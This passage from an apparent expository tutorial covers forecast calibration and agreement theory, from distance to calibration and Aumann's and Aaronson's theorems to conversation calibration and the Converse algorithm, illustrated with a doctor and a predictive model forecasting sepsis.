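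The distance also cannot exceed the calibration error. Any forecasts become perfectly calibrated if each is replaced with the average outcome on the days that had the same forecast. In the ten-day table in the first section, this moves four forecasts from 0.2 to 0.25 and four from 0.8 to 0.75. The total change is 0.4, which equals the calibration error. Another calibrated sequence may be closer to the original forecasts, as the constant 0.5 is for the alternating forecaster.

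### Almost one step ahead

Qiao and Zheng proved that some randomised forecaster keeps the expected distance to calibration within order √T against any adversary, but finding it would require solving a game whose size is doubly exponential in T. They asked for an explicit, efficient and deterministic method. Within months, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) presented one, called Almost-One-Step-Ahead, in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T + 1 Distance to Calibration*.

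Like Foster's rule from the previous section, the method keeps a running balance for each possible forecast, here 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. Every day has three steps:

1. Find two neighbouring values such that the lower one's balance is zero or positive and the upper one's is zero or negative. Such a pair always exists, for the same reason as in Foster's rule.
2. Announce either of the two. The choice does not matter.
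3. After seeing the weather, enter the day in the balance of the value that was nearer to the outcome. This is the upper value if it rained and the lower value if it stayed dry, whichever of them the forecaster announced.

The last step, which is new, is to record the forecasts of an imaginary forecaster. Each morning this forecaster settles on the same pair of values as the real one, but it picks between them after seeing the weather.

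This example uses a coarse grid of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the previous section's adversary, which makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half. The forecaster picks the lowest pair that qualifies and announces the lower value in that pair. All balances start at zero.

| Day | Pair | Announced | Weather | Credited to | New balance of that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0.25 | 0 | Rain | 0.25 | +0.75 |
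| 2 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.25 | Rain | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.5 | Dry | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.25 | Rain | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.5 | Dry | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.25 | Rain | 0.5 | +0.5 |

On day 2, the pair 0 and 0.25 no longer qualifies because 0.25 now has a positive balance, so the forecaster moves up. On day 3, 0.5 also has a positive balance, and the forecaster moves up again. The dry weather then clears that balance, and the last two steps repeat.

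The announced forecasts have a calibration error of 4.25 over six days. It rained on the one day with forecast 0 and on all three days with forecast 0.25, and it stayed dry on both days with forecast 0.5, so the gaps are 1, 2.25 and 1. The credited forecasts have a much smaller calibration error of 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. They differ from the announced forecasts by 0.25 on four of the six days, or 1 in total, and can be made perfectly calibrated by changing them by at most 1.25 in total. The announced forecasts' distance to calibration is therefore at most 1 + 1.25 = 2.25.

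The general proof has the same two parts.

In the credited forecasts, a value receives a rainy day only as the upper member of a pair, when its balance is zero or negative, and the rain raises that balance by at most 1. It receives a dry day only as the lower member, when its balance is zero or positive, and the dry day lowers the balance by at most 1. Every balance therefore stays between −1 and 1. The grid has m + 1 values, so the calibration error of the credited forecasts never exceeds m + 1, however long the sequence is.

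Each announced forecast is within 1/m of the credited one because both belong to the same pair. Over T days, the total difference is therefore at most T/m.

Together, these give

distance to calibration ≤ T/m + m + 1

A finer grid reduces the first term and increases the second. With m = √T, the bound is 2√T + 1. For 10,000 days, the forecaster uses steps of 0.01, and the distance is at most 201, or about 0.02 per day.

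This guarantee involves no probabilities and holds on every sequence, even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the weather. The pair is already fixed by then, so the adversary only determines which member is credited. The guarantee therefore still applies when a doctor responds to a forecast and changes the outcome.

Choosing m = √T requires knowing T in advance, but a party to a conversation doesn't know how many days will reach, say, round 7 with a given forecast from the other side. Collina and colleagues use a standard doubling trick to handle this. The forecaster plans for a short run and, each time a run ends, starts afresh with one twice as long. The distance is still of order √T.

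### Why √T is the limit

Qiao and Zheng show that against a fair coin, a forecaster can keep the expected distance to order (log T)^(3/2), far below √T, so coin tosses don't rule out beating √T here. If it has rained too often on the days with forecast 0.5, the forecaster switches to a slightly higher number. The coin is still fair, so the new forecasts are a little too high, which offsets the earlier ones that turned out too low. A tiny shift in the forecasts then merges the two groups into one that is calibrated. Qiao and Zheng could prove only that a cleverer adversary forces a distance of order T^(1/3).

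*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, November 2026) closed the gap, using proof ideas developed partly by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The paper's adversary sets the chance of rain based on the forecaster's record. Let S be the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. With T = 10,000, the chance of rain is about 0.5 + S/133. If S reaches 20, the chance is 65 percent, and a forecaster who wants to bring S down must announce more than that. If S falls to −20, the chance is 35 percent, and the forecaster must announce less than that to bring S back up.

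A forecaster who keeps correcting the record thus ends up with high forecasts that are too high and low forecasts that are too low. These errors lie on opposite sides of one half, so small shifts cannot merge them. If the forecaster does not correct the record, S drifts like a random walk until it reaches about 33 in either direction. From then on, the adversary repeats whichever weather keeps S from shrinking. Either way, the distance is of order √T. Ji and Gu's lower bound on the expected distance is 9√T/310 for every forecaster. For a million days, this is about 29, while Almost-One-Step-Ahead guarantees at most 2,001. Both bounds grow as √T, so only the constant factor is unsettled.

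### What the weaker measure gives up

Forecasts with a small distance to calibration can still be unsafe to act on. If someone follows the forecaster who alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 and takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.5, they will carry it on every dry day and get wet on every rainy one. The distance to calibration is at most 0.01 per day, and moving the two forecasts closer to 0.5 would make it as small as one likes without improving any of these decisions.

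Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, argue that ordinary calibration error has the opposite fault. If it rains on 20 percent of days when the forecast is 0.4 and on 80 percent when it is 0.6, the calibration error is 0.2 per day. But the umbrella carrier loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts to 0.2 and 0.8 would not change any decision. Hu and Wu therefore measure the largest gain in payoff that correcting the forecasts could give a user in any decision problem. Their randomised forecaster keeps the total at order √T log T, which is lower than any forecaster can achieve for calibration error. No deterministic forecaster could match this, since the below-one-half adversary would mislead the umbrella carrier every day.

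The weaker measure is enough for two parties exchanging forecasts. The bound on the length of their conversations relies on squared error, and moving a forecast by x changes its squared error by at most 2x. Forecasts within distance D of a calibrated sequence therefore have a total squared error within 2D of that sequence's. After a million days of Almost-One-Step-Ahead, the difference is at most 4,002, or about 0.004 per day.

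## Two Bayesians with a common prior exchange expectations

The forecasters in the last two sections needed a record of past outcomes but no beliefs about the weather. In the older theory of agreement, two parties, Alice and Bob, discuss a single unknown without such a record. Instead, each assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. They start from the same probabilities, their common prior, and differ only in what they have observed since.

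In a small example, there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Alice observes which of three cells contains the true state: {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}. Bob's cells are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. They want to know the probability that the true state is 3 or 4. Suppose the true state is 1. Alice knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so her probability is 1/3. Bob knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his is 1/2. These updated probabilities are their posteriors.

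### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

Knowing each other's posteriors is not enough for agreement, as the nine-state example shows. Alice can tell that Bob's cell is {1,2,3,4} and his posterior is 1/2. Bob can't tell whether Alice's cell is {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, but her posterior is 1/3 in both. So each knows the other's posterior before anyone speaks, and they still disagree. But Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his posterior, because he thinks the state might be 4, in which case Alice couldn't rule out 5 and 6, where his posterior is 0. Their posteriors are therefore not common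 knowledge.

The proof uses a simpler description of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout some set S of states that contains the true state and is both a union of Alice's cells and a union of Bob's. Suppose Alice's posterior is q and Bob's is r everywhere in S. The event then makes up a fraction q of the probability in each of Alice's cells, and so a fraction q of the probability in S. Adding up Bob's cells gives a fraction r of the same total, so q = r.

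Aumann published this theorem "with some diffidence", because the mathematics is trivial once the definitions are in place. The theorem describes only the end of a conversation, not how posteriors become common knowledge or how long that takes. Aumann does discuss an example in which two people have each tossed the same coin of unknown bias. One has seen three heads and a tail, the other a head and three tails, and neither knows how many tosses the other made. Starting from a uniform prior on the bias, they announce 2/3 and 1/3 for heads on the next toss. Since 2/3 could also come from a single toss, neither knows how much weight to give the other's number. Aumann concludes that they will keep exchanging revised posteriors until the two match, but gives no limit on the number of revisions.

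### The dialogue

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied this kind of exchange in *We Can't Disagree Forever*. The parties take turns announcing their posteriors, taking into account everything said so far. With the nine states and true state 1, the conversation goes as follows.

| Round | Speaker | Statement | States ruled out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 (she would have said 0) | 1 to 6 |
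| 2 | Bob | 1/2 | 5, 6 (he would have said 0) | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Alice | 1/3 | 4 (she would have said 1) | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | Bob | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Alice says 1/3 twice, but Bob learns something new the second time. If the state were 4, his statement would have ruled out 5 and 6 for her, and she would now be certain of the event. Since she repeats 1/3, he can infer that the state is not 4. The three remaining states form a whole cell for both parties, and both posteriors are 1/3 in all three, so the posteriors are now common knowledge.

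The same reasoning shows that every such dialogue ends if the number of states is finite. Each statement either rules out at least one state or gives the listener no information. If Alice and Bob make uninformative statements one after the other, both posteriors are constant over the remaining states. The posteriors are then common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal. With n states, at most n − 1 statements can be informative, so the dialogue ends after at most about 2n statements.

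This limit is useless for a patient described by 100 yes-or-no facts, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. No fixed limit holds for every conversation either. For any n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct an example in which the two parties repeat their conflicting posteriors unchanged for n − 1 steps and then agree.

Forty years later, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, proved that almost any finite list of forecasts could start a conversation between two perfect Bayesians. The only exception is a list in which someone claims certainty and the next forecast differs. For example, Alice and Bob could each say 1/4 twice and then settle on 3/4.

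The construction builds a dialogue backwards, adding one forecast at a time to the front. Suppose Bob opens a dialogue and we want Alice to say 0.9 before he speaks. We add two states to each of her cells, one where the event happens and one where it doesn't, and let Bob recognise each kind when it occurs. We choose their probabilities to make Alice's posterior 0.9 in every cell, so Bob learns nothing from her forecast. Alice then learns from Bob's opening forecast that none of the added states is the true one, since he would otherwise have said 0 or 1. The rest of the original dialogue follows unchanged. This step can be repeated to add any number of forecasts.

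### Aaronson's bound

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2004), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with the conjecture that Bayesian conversations might be absurdly long, which would explain why honest and rational people disagree. He proved the opposite. Let Alice and Bob estimate any quantity between 0 and 1 by announcing their current expectations in turn. After at most

1/(δε²)

messages, their expectations differ by no more than ε, except with probability δ. The number of states does not appear. For ε = δ = ¼, the limit is 64 messages, whether the parties hold ten facts or ten million. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, it is 4,000.

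The proof follows the mean square of the latest forecast, averaged over all the states that might have been the true one. In the nine-state example:

| Round | Forecast in states 1–3 | In state 4 | In states 5–6 | In states 7–9 | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Alice) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/27 |
| 2 (Bob) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 3/27 |
| 3 (Alice) | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4/27 |
| 4 (Bob) | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4/27 |

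When Bob replies, he knows Alice's forecast as well as his own observation. Over all the states in which she says v, his replies must therefore average v. In the table, Alice opens with 1/3 in six states, and Bob's replies in those states are four halves and two zeros, which average 1/3. Numbers that vary around v have a larger mean square than v itself, and the increase equals their mean squared distance from v. If A is Alice's forecast and B is Bob's reply, then

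mean of B² − mean of A² = mean of (B − A)²

Suppose the two forecasts still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ. Then the right-hand side is more than δε², so the message has raised the mean square by more than δε². Since the mean square lies between 0 and 1, there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

A rising mean square is equivalent to a falling squared error. In the example, the expected squared error is 4/27 in the first round, then 3/27, 2/27 and 2/27. Collina and colleagues recover Aaronson's bound without a prior, using calibration and tracking squared error over recorded days.

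The averaging step, which Aaronson credits to Robin Hanson, also shows how differently these parties behave from ordinary people. Suppose Bob gives a 5 percent chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice answers 90 percent. If they were ordinary people, she might expect him to raise his forecast to 10 or 15 percent out of politeness. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she must expect his next forecast to be 90 percent on average.

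The probability δ is measured under the shared prior, so the theorem implies that both parties enter the conversation expecting to agree soon. The long dialogues of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, in which agreement comes slowly, can still happen, but the parties must have thought them unlikely. If the prior is badly wrong about the world, such dialogues could be common, and Aaronson sees little hope of proving anything in that case.

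### Short messages and lower bounds

An expectation is a real number and could take infinitely many digits to write down, so even a few messages could require a lot of communication. Aaronson rules this out with an imaginary listener, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears the whole conversation but has no observations of his own. Alice and Bob can both work out Charlie's current expectation. Each speaker says "high" if their own expectation is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

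Two bits are enough for such a message. If Alice and Bob differ by more than ε, at least one of them differs from Charlie by more than ε/2, and the next messages will noticeably shift someone's expectation. The mean square of Alice's, Bob's or Charlie's expectation then rises by a fixed multiple of δε². The limit is still of order 1/(δε²), but the constant in Aaronson's proof is 3,072, which he did not try to optimise.

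The exchange of expectations can really take almost that long. Let Alice and Bob each hold a row of coin tosses, recorded as +1 or −1, written x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, …. The quantity they want is

½ + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …)

cut off at 0 and 1. Alice's opening forecast reveals x₁. Bob can now evaluate x₁y₁, which moves his expectation 2ε away from hers. His reply reveals y₁, which lets Alice evaluate y₁x₂ and moves her away again. Every message settles one disagreement and creates another, and with rows of a suitable length this continues for about 1/ε² messages, up to a logarithmic factor.

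Another protocol handles the same problem with one message from each side. Each party sends the first few coins in its row, replacing later ones with random bits more and more often. If the parties stopped after some coin instead, the next term would leave them 2ε apart. Gradual replacement spreads that gap over many small terms, which mostly cancel. Announcing expectations is therefore not always the quickest way to agree.

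Aaronson's lower bound for general protocols is much smaller. If Alice and Bob each hold a long number and want the average of the two, each must send about log(1/ε) bits, roughly the leading digits of their number. He left open whether there is a problem for which every protocol needs a number of bits that grows like a power of 1/ε.

### The cost of computing the forecasts

Even a short conversation is impractical if each message takes billions of years to compute. When each party holds n bits, an exact expectation can involve a sum over 2ⁿ states. Aaronson therefore allows the parties only to evaluate the quantity in any given state and to draw random states from those that either party would consider possible before the conversation.

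Alice can then estimate her opening expectation from a sample. To interpret Bob's reply, she must estimate what he would have said in each sampled state, which requires sampling the states he would consider possible there. To interpret his next reply, she must also sample what he would think she thinks. These samples form a tree with one level for every message.

A small sampling error can still change Alice's message if her expectation is almost exactly on the line between "high" and "medium". Aaronson solves this by having both parties add random noise, at most about ε/40, to the numbers they send, which makes small errors undetectable. The noisy exchange still needs no more than 2/(δε²) messages.

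He sets a demanding standard for success. A referee who knows the true state and reads the whole transcript must be almost unable to tell whether the parties computed their expectations exactly or by sampling. Some such standard is necessary because two parties could agree immediately by ignoring all their evidence and both saying 1/3.

The number of samples and evaluations the procedure uses does not depend on the number of states, but it grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε, with an exponent of order 1/(δ³ε⁶) times a logarithm. Even for ε = δ = ½, a tolerance at which 0.3 and 0.7 count as agreement, it exceeds 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴. The number is this large mostly because Alice is assumed to be unable to directly sample states that fit the conversation so far, so she has to draw a vast number of states and discard nearly all of them. Aaronson expected that real parties could do better and conjectured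 that the exponent could fall to order 1/(δε²), which would still be 1,000 for ε = δ = 0.1.

### Doubts about the assumptions

If neither the length of the conversation nor the number of states prevents agreement, the main obstacle seems to be the lack of a common prior. John Harsanyi, the best-known defender of the common prior assumption, argued that rational people can assign different probabilities only because they have different information. Aumann admits that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. But he does not think the evidence is conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning, such as those Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented.

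Aaronson adds a regress argument. If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, perhaps their friends or teachers. Before that influence they had the same prior, so the apparent difference in priors is really a difference in experience. If we keep tracing the causes back, we reach their genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion they would have reversed with different genes. This is a reason to be humble about one's prior, but it does not give two people a shared one. The argument is even weaker for a doctor and a diagnostic model, which have no common starting point.

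Each party must also know how the other's observations work. Suppose Bob wrongly thinks that Alice's cells are {1,2,9}, {3,5,6} and {4,7,8}. When he hears her say 1/3, he rules out 1, 2 and 9, which leaves 3 and 4. He then announces that the event is certain, although the true state is 1 and the event is false. Aumann replies that assuming each party knows this about the other loses no generality in principle, because a full description of a state includes how each person receives information. That makes the list of states enormous. Aaronson also points out that a brain that stores n bits would have to reason about all the possible contents of another n-bit brain, a puzzle he leaves unresolved.

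Exact posteriors are suspicious for a different reason, which is that their small differences can reveal private information. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) show that long dialogues depend on coincidences, and that with probability 1 the exchange takes a single step and gives the same posterior as sharing all the information directly. If state 1 were 1 percent more likely than the others, Alice's opening forecast would be 0.332 in the cell {1,2,3} and 0.333 in {4,5,6}, so Bob could read her cell off the third decimal place. No doctor uses a forecast that way, so such quick agreement is weak evidence about real conversations. Aaronson's bound is more convincing because it still holds when the parties say only "high", "medium" or "low".

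### Almost common knowledge

Real conversations rarely produce perfect common knowledge, but Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed that a small departure from it allows only a small disagreement. Zvika Neeman later sharpened their result. They replace knowing a fact with giving it probability at least p. Pacuit and Yang (2025) state the theorem in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*. If two parties with a common prior have "common p-belief" of their posteriors, the posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. With p = 0.95, the gap is at most 0.05.

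In June 2026, Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, gave a version that also covers continuous quantities. In Aumann's proof, both parties can recognise the set S exactly, and the posteriors are constant throughout it. Pawlowitsch and colleagues allow errors in both conditions. Each party may misidentify S by up to a fraction a of its probability, and the statement about the posteriors may fail on up to a fraction b of it. If 3a + 2b is at most 1, the posteriors differ by no more than

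(2a + b)/(1 + a)

With a = b = 0.01, the bound is just under 0.03. If the parties know only a range for each posterior, the bound increases by the sum of the ranges' widths.

They apply the same approach to conversations over a noisy channel. If the noise in each message has variance at most v and the quantity has variance V, then in the long run the expected squared difference between the two parties' expectations is at most 2√(vV). This holds for any noise distribution, but the guarantee is fairly weak. For a yes-or-no outcome, V is at most ¼, so noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point gives a bound of 0.01 on the squared difference, which still allows a typical gap of ten percentage points. The theorem also describes only the limit of an endless exchange. Aaronson's noisy protocol has a bound on the number of messages because the parties choose the noise themselves and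 keep it small compared with ε.

### Different priors and many questions

Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, drops the common prior and asks a group of people and AI systems to agree on many questions at once. With N parties, M questions and D possible states per question, Nayebi's protocol needs a number of messages of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

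The second term comes from Aaronson's theorem, extended to a group and to many questions. The first arises because the parties have different priors. They exchange forecasts until some single distribution could have produced everyone's current beliefs, then treat that distribution as their common prior. Each informative message splits at least one party's cells, and in the worst case this continues until the parties have revealed everything they know. The limit therefore depends on the number of states again, a dependence Aaronson had removed.

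The dependence on D may be unavoidable when the parties build a common prior in this way. Nayebi proves that, for a class of such protocols in which each bit changes the odds by at most a constant factor, some problems require at least order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the priors are. The lower bound for all protocols is only MN² log(1/ε), which does not depend on D.

Nayebi treats the questions as values that people might want an AI system to share, and concludes that encoding all of them makes alignment impractical. The growth with M does occur for the worst-case questions in the proof, which are unrelated. But people's values may overlap a good deal, so an answer to one question could shorten the discussion of the next.

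Limited computing power makes the upper bounds far worse, though the formula for them is loose. In Nayebi's example, it gives about 10 to the power 10¹³ computing steps for two parties who already share a prior, with one question, one possible state and ε = δ = ½, even though a single possible state leaves them nothing to disagree about. A lower bound for protocols that use trees of samples, as Aaronson's does, is a better indication of the difficulty. If the two priors differ only over a very rare state, the parties must draw enough samples to come across it, and for some priors that number grows exponentially with D.

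## Conversation calibration: what it requires and how to achieve it

A Bayesian takes account of everything said so far before replying, which requires a prior and a great deal of computation. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina and colleagues keep just one consequence of this behaviour, which they call conversation calibration. It requires a party's forecasts to be right on average even among the days on which the other party had just made a given forecast. Anyone can check this against a record of past conversations.

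Suppose that on 100 days the model opens by predicting a 0.4 chance of sepsis. The doctor examines each day's patient and replies 0.2 on 50 of those days and 0.6 on the other 50. She meets the condition if sepsis develops in 10 of the patients she gave 0.2 and 30 of the patients she gave 0.6.

In its exact form, the condition covers every round k in which a party speaks and every pair of forecasts v and v′:

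Σ (v − yₜ) = 0, summed over the days when the party forecasts v in round k and the other party forecast v′ in round k − 1

For v′ = 0.4 and v = 0.2, the sum is 50 × 0.2 − 10 = 0. For v = 0.6, it is 50 × 0.6 − 30 = 0.

This tests the doctor's replies, not the model's opening forecast of 0.4. If she had replied 0.2 and 0.8, and sepsis had followed in 10 and 40 cases respectively, she would still have passed, even though half the patients would have had sepsis and the model's forecast would have been too low.

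The model is tested in round 3. None of the 100 conversations has ended by then, because the forecasts still differ by more than the tolerance of 0.05. If the model repeats 0.4 for every patient, it fails in both of the doctor's groups. Its forecasts imply 20 cases among the patients the doctor put at 0.2, where there are 10, and 20 among those she put at 0.6, where there are 30. The model could pass by adopting the doctor's forecasts, which would end the conversations. It could also use its own data to divide her groups further. For example, it could split the 50 patients at 0.2 into 25 at 0 and 25 at 0.4, which would be calibrated if all ten cases were among those at 0.4.

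The test for round k uses only the days on which the conversation reaches that round. This matters because conversations run long when the doctor and the model keep disagreeing about a patient, and a forecaster who is reliable for most patients may do badly on such patients.

The definition doesn't constrain the opening forecast, because no forecast precedes it. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* uses a variant that requires the opening forecast to be calibrated too. It also replaces sums over recorded days with probabilities for a randomly drawn case. The chance of the outcome, given the last two forecasts, must equal the more recent of those forecasts.

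### Why only the last forecast counts

The tutorial by Collina and colleagues compares conversation calibration with a weaker and a stronger demand.

The weaker requirement is calibration in each round separately. Both parties in the first section's endless conversation meet it, because it does not relate one party's forecasts to the other's.

The stronger requirement is that forecasts be right on average for every possible course of the conversation so far. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets it, but there are too many cases for anyone working from records to do so. Even if both parties use only ten forecast values, each new forecast multiplies the number of possible conversations by ten.

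| Forecasts that define a case | Cases in round k | Round 2 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own forecast | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Own forecast and the one just received | 10² | 100 | 100 |
| All forecasts so far | 10ᵏ | 100 | 1,000,000 |

If a million conversations reached round 6, each possible course of the conversation would have an average of one patient, which is too few to check whether a forecast of 0.3 was right. Each pair of consecutive forecasts would have an average of 10,000 patients.

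Conversation calibration implies calibration in each round, since summing the exact condition over all values of v′ gives the ordinary one. But it allows some errors that the strongest requirement would rule out. For example, in round 7 the model's forecasts may be too low for patients to whom the doctor first gave 0.9, as long as errors on other patients with the same latest forecast from the doctor cancel this out. The bound on conversation length still holds because its proof compares each forecast only with the other party's preceding one.

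### Buckets and allowed error

The exact condition is too strict for real forecasts. A doctor who forecasts 0.41 one day and 0.4137 another may never repeat a number, and then each case contains only one day. Collina and colleagues therefore sort the other party's forecasts into buckets of equal width.

*Collaborative Prediction via Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Goel, 2025) gives an example in which the human speaks first. The human opens with 22, 23 and 25 percent on three days, and the AI system replies with 49, 25 and 52 percent. The three openings are close enough to share a bucket, and the replies of 49 and 52 percent are also close. If the AI system is conversation calibrated, the outcomes on days like the first and third should therefore average about 50 percent.

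A party's own forecasts do not need buckets, because the definition measures their error by distance to calibration, which barely changes when the forecasts barely change. Two functions set the standard. The bucket width over T days is g(T), and f(n) is the largest distance allowed on n days. A party is (f, g)-conversation-calibrated if, for every round in which it speaks and every bucket,

distance to calibration on the days in the bucket ≤ f(number of days in the bucket)

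Typical choices are f(n) = √n, up to a constant factor, and g(T) = T^(−1/3). In the running example, all 100 openings of 0.4 fall into one bucket, and f(100) = 10. Suppose sepsis develops in 12 of the 50 patients for whom the doctor replies 0.2 and 29 of the 50 for whom she replies 0.6, instead of 10 and 30. Changing her replies to 0.24 and 0.58 would make them perfectly calibrated. The total change is 50 × 0.04 + 50 × 0.02 = 3, well below the limit of 10, so she passes.

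Almost anyone would pass with so few days. Suppose the doctor's replies are worthless, and 20 of the 50 patients in each group develop sepsis. With hindsight, we can change ten of her 0.2s to 0.6 for patients who developed sepsis, and ten of her 0.6s to 0.2 for patients who did not. The changed forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with 10 cases among 50 patients at 0.2 and 30 among 50 at 0.6. The total change is 20 × 0.4 = 8, which is still below 10.

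Over 10,000 days with the same proportions, she fails. Her squared error averages 0.28 per day, while perfectly calibrated forecasts for the same patients would average at most 0.24, the error of always forecasting 0.4. Moving a forecast by x changes its squared error by at most 2x, so the difference of 0.04 means her distance to calibration is at least 0.02 per day. Her total distance is therefore at least 200, which is more than f(10,000) = 100.

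*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) uses a stricter condition called low conversation swap regret. For each pair of a party's own forecast and the forecast it just received, swap regret is how much the best rule from some class would have reduced the party's squared error. If the class includes constant forecasts, low swap regret implies conversation calibration. For example, suppose 15 of the 50 patients at 0.2 develop sepsis. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have reduced the squared error by 50 × 0.1² = 0.5, and the gap between expected and actual cases is 5. In general, a regret of R on n days allows a gap of at most √(nR), which here is √(50 × 0.5) = 5. Because of the square root, even a small regret per day can allow a noticeable bias.

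### The Converse algorithm

Collina and colleagues give a method, called Converse, that makes any predictive model conversation calibrated without retraining it. When the model talks to a doctor, each day goes as follows:

1. In round 1, announce the original model's forecast for the patient.
2. If the doctor's reply is within the tolerance of the model's last forecast, accept it and stop.
3. Otherwise, find the bucket that contains her reply. Converse keeps a separate calibrated forecaster for each round and bucket. Announce the forecast of the one for this round and bucket, and return to step 2 if she still disagrees.
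4. At the end of the day, enter the outcome in the record of every forecaster that spoke.

The separate forecasters are copies of the Almost-One-Step-Ahead method. In the running example, one copy handles round 3 on the days when the doctor has just said something near 0.2. If the same pattern continues for long enough, its forecasts settle near 0.2, and those of the copy for 0.6 settle near 0.6. If the doctor exaggerated and gave the same patients 0.1 and 0.7, the copies would still settle near 0.2 and 0.6, because they learn what tends to happen after each of her forecasts.

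Converse meets the condition with any partner. In any round, each day belongs to exactly one bucket, so each copy works on its own list of days, without interference from the others. The doctor's replies determine which copy handles which day, and her treatment may affect the outcomes. But each copy still receives some sequence of outcomes, and the guarantee for Almost-One-Step-Ahead holds for every sequence.

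Narrower buckets describe the doctor's forecast more precisely but leave each copy with fewer days to learn from. For a million days, a width of T^(−1/3) is 0.01, which gives 100 buckets. If every conversation reaches round 3 and the days are spread evenly, each copy handles 10,000 days. If a copy were given this number in advance, it could keep its distance to calibration to at most 201. The total over all 100 copies, divided by the million days, is then about 0.02 per day. With buckets a tenth as wide, the same calculation gives about 0.06 per day.

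### What Converse ignores

Converse uses the patient's laboratory results only for the opening forecast in round 1. Later forecasts depend only on the round, the doctor's latest forecast and the record of past conversations. They don't depend directly on the model's own opening forecast, so a reply of 0.6 leads to the same copy whether the model opened with 0.4 or 0.9. The information about the patient in the opening forecast affects later ones only if the doctor has taken it into account.

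A conversation can make accurate forecasts worse. Suppose the original model is always right, with opening forecasts of 0 for half the patients and 1 for the rest, and the doctor replies 0.5 every time. If the two kinds of patient arrive in random order, Converse's later forecasts settle near 0.5 and the parties agree on that, which raises the squared error from 0 to about 0.25 per day. Converse meets its condition, but the doctor does not, because the doctor replies 0.5 even when the opening forecast is 0, and none of those patients develop sepsis. So Converse alone cannot guarantee that a conversation improves on the model's opening forecast.

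Converse also does not correct any miscalibration in the opening forecast. The tutorial's remedy is a form of calibeating that runs one calibrated forecaster for each value the original model can output.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* keeps using each party's current view of the case and corrects only how the party reports it. The paper models two common distortions: over- or underconfidence, and anchoring, in which a party's report moves towards whatever the other side last said. Suppose the model predicts a 0.4 chance of sepsis in two groups of cases, and the doctor's evidence supports 0.2 in one group and 0.6 in the other. If she moves only halfway from 0.4 to what her evidence supports, she replies 0.3 and 0.5. In past conversations where the model predicted 0.4, sepsis followed in 20 percent of cases when she replied 0.3 and in 60 percent when she replied 0.5. A correction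 learned from those conversations replaces her replies with 0.2 and 0.6.

In a simplified setting, the paper proves that such a correction recovers the undistorted forecast, provided that different beliefs still lead to different replies. If the doctor repeats 0.4 regardless of her evidence, no correction can recover that evidence. The proof also assumes that the learned relationship holds for future cases. Converse does not need this assumption, so the better method depends on whether changes in behaviour or the loss of case information is the greater concern.

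### Why Bayesians meet the condition

Bayesian reasoners with a correct prior are conversation calibrated, so the new condition covers the ideal reasoners in the older theory. For this result, Collina and colleagues assume that each day's patient is drawn independently from a distribution the doctor knows. Each time she speaks, she announces her posterior expectation of the outcome, given her observations and everything said so far.

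The proof uses a thought experiment. Just before the doctor speaks in round k, we discard the patient's actual outcome and draw a new one from her posterior. If her posterior is 0.2, the patient now develops sepsis with probability 0.2, regardless of the original outcome.

The redraw does not change the statistics of the record up to that point. Among all the possible patients who would have given the doctor the same observations and led to the same conversation, 20 percent develop sepsis, by the definition of a posterior. The redraw may change which ones do, but not the proportion. If A is everything the doctor knows and B is the outcome, then redrawing B from its distribution given A leaves the joint distribution of (A, B) unchanged.

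With the redraw, the doctor announces the true chance of sepsis just before the outcome is drawn. Her errors then average out over time, as in Dawid's theorem, even on only the days when the model has just said 0.4 and she replies 0.2. The real record has the same statistics as the redrawn one, so her real forecasts are calibrated too.

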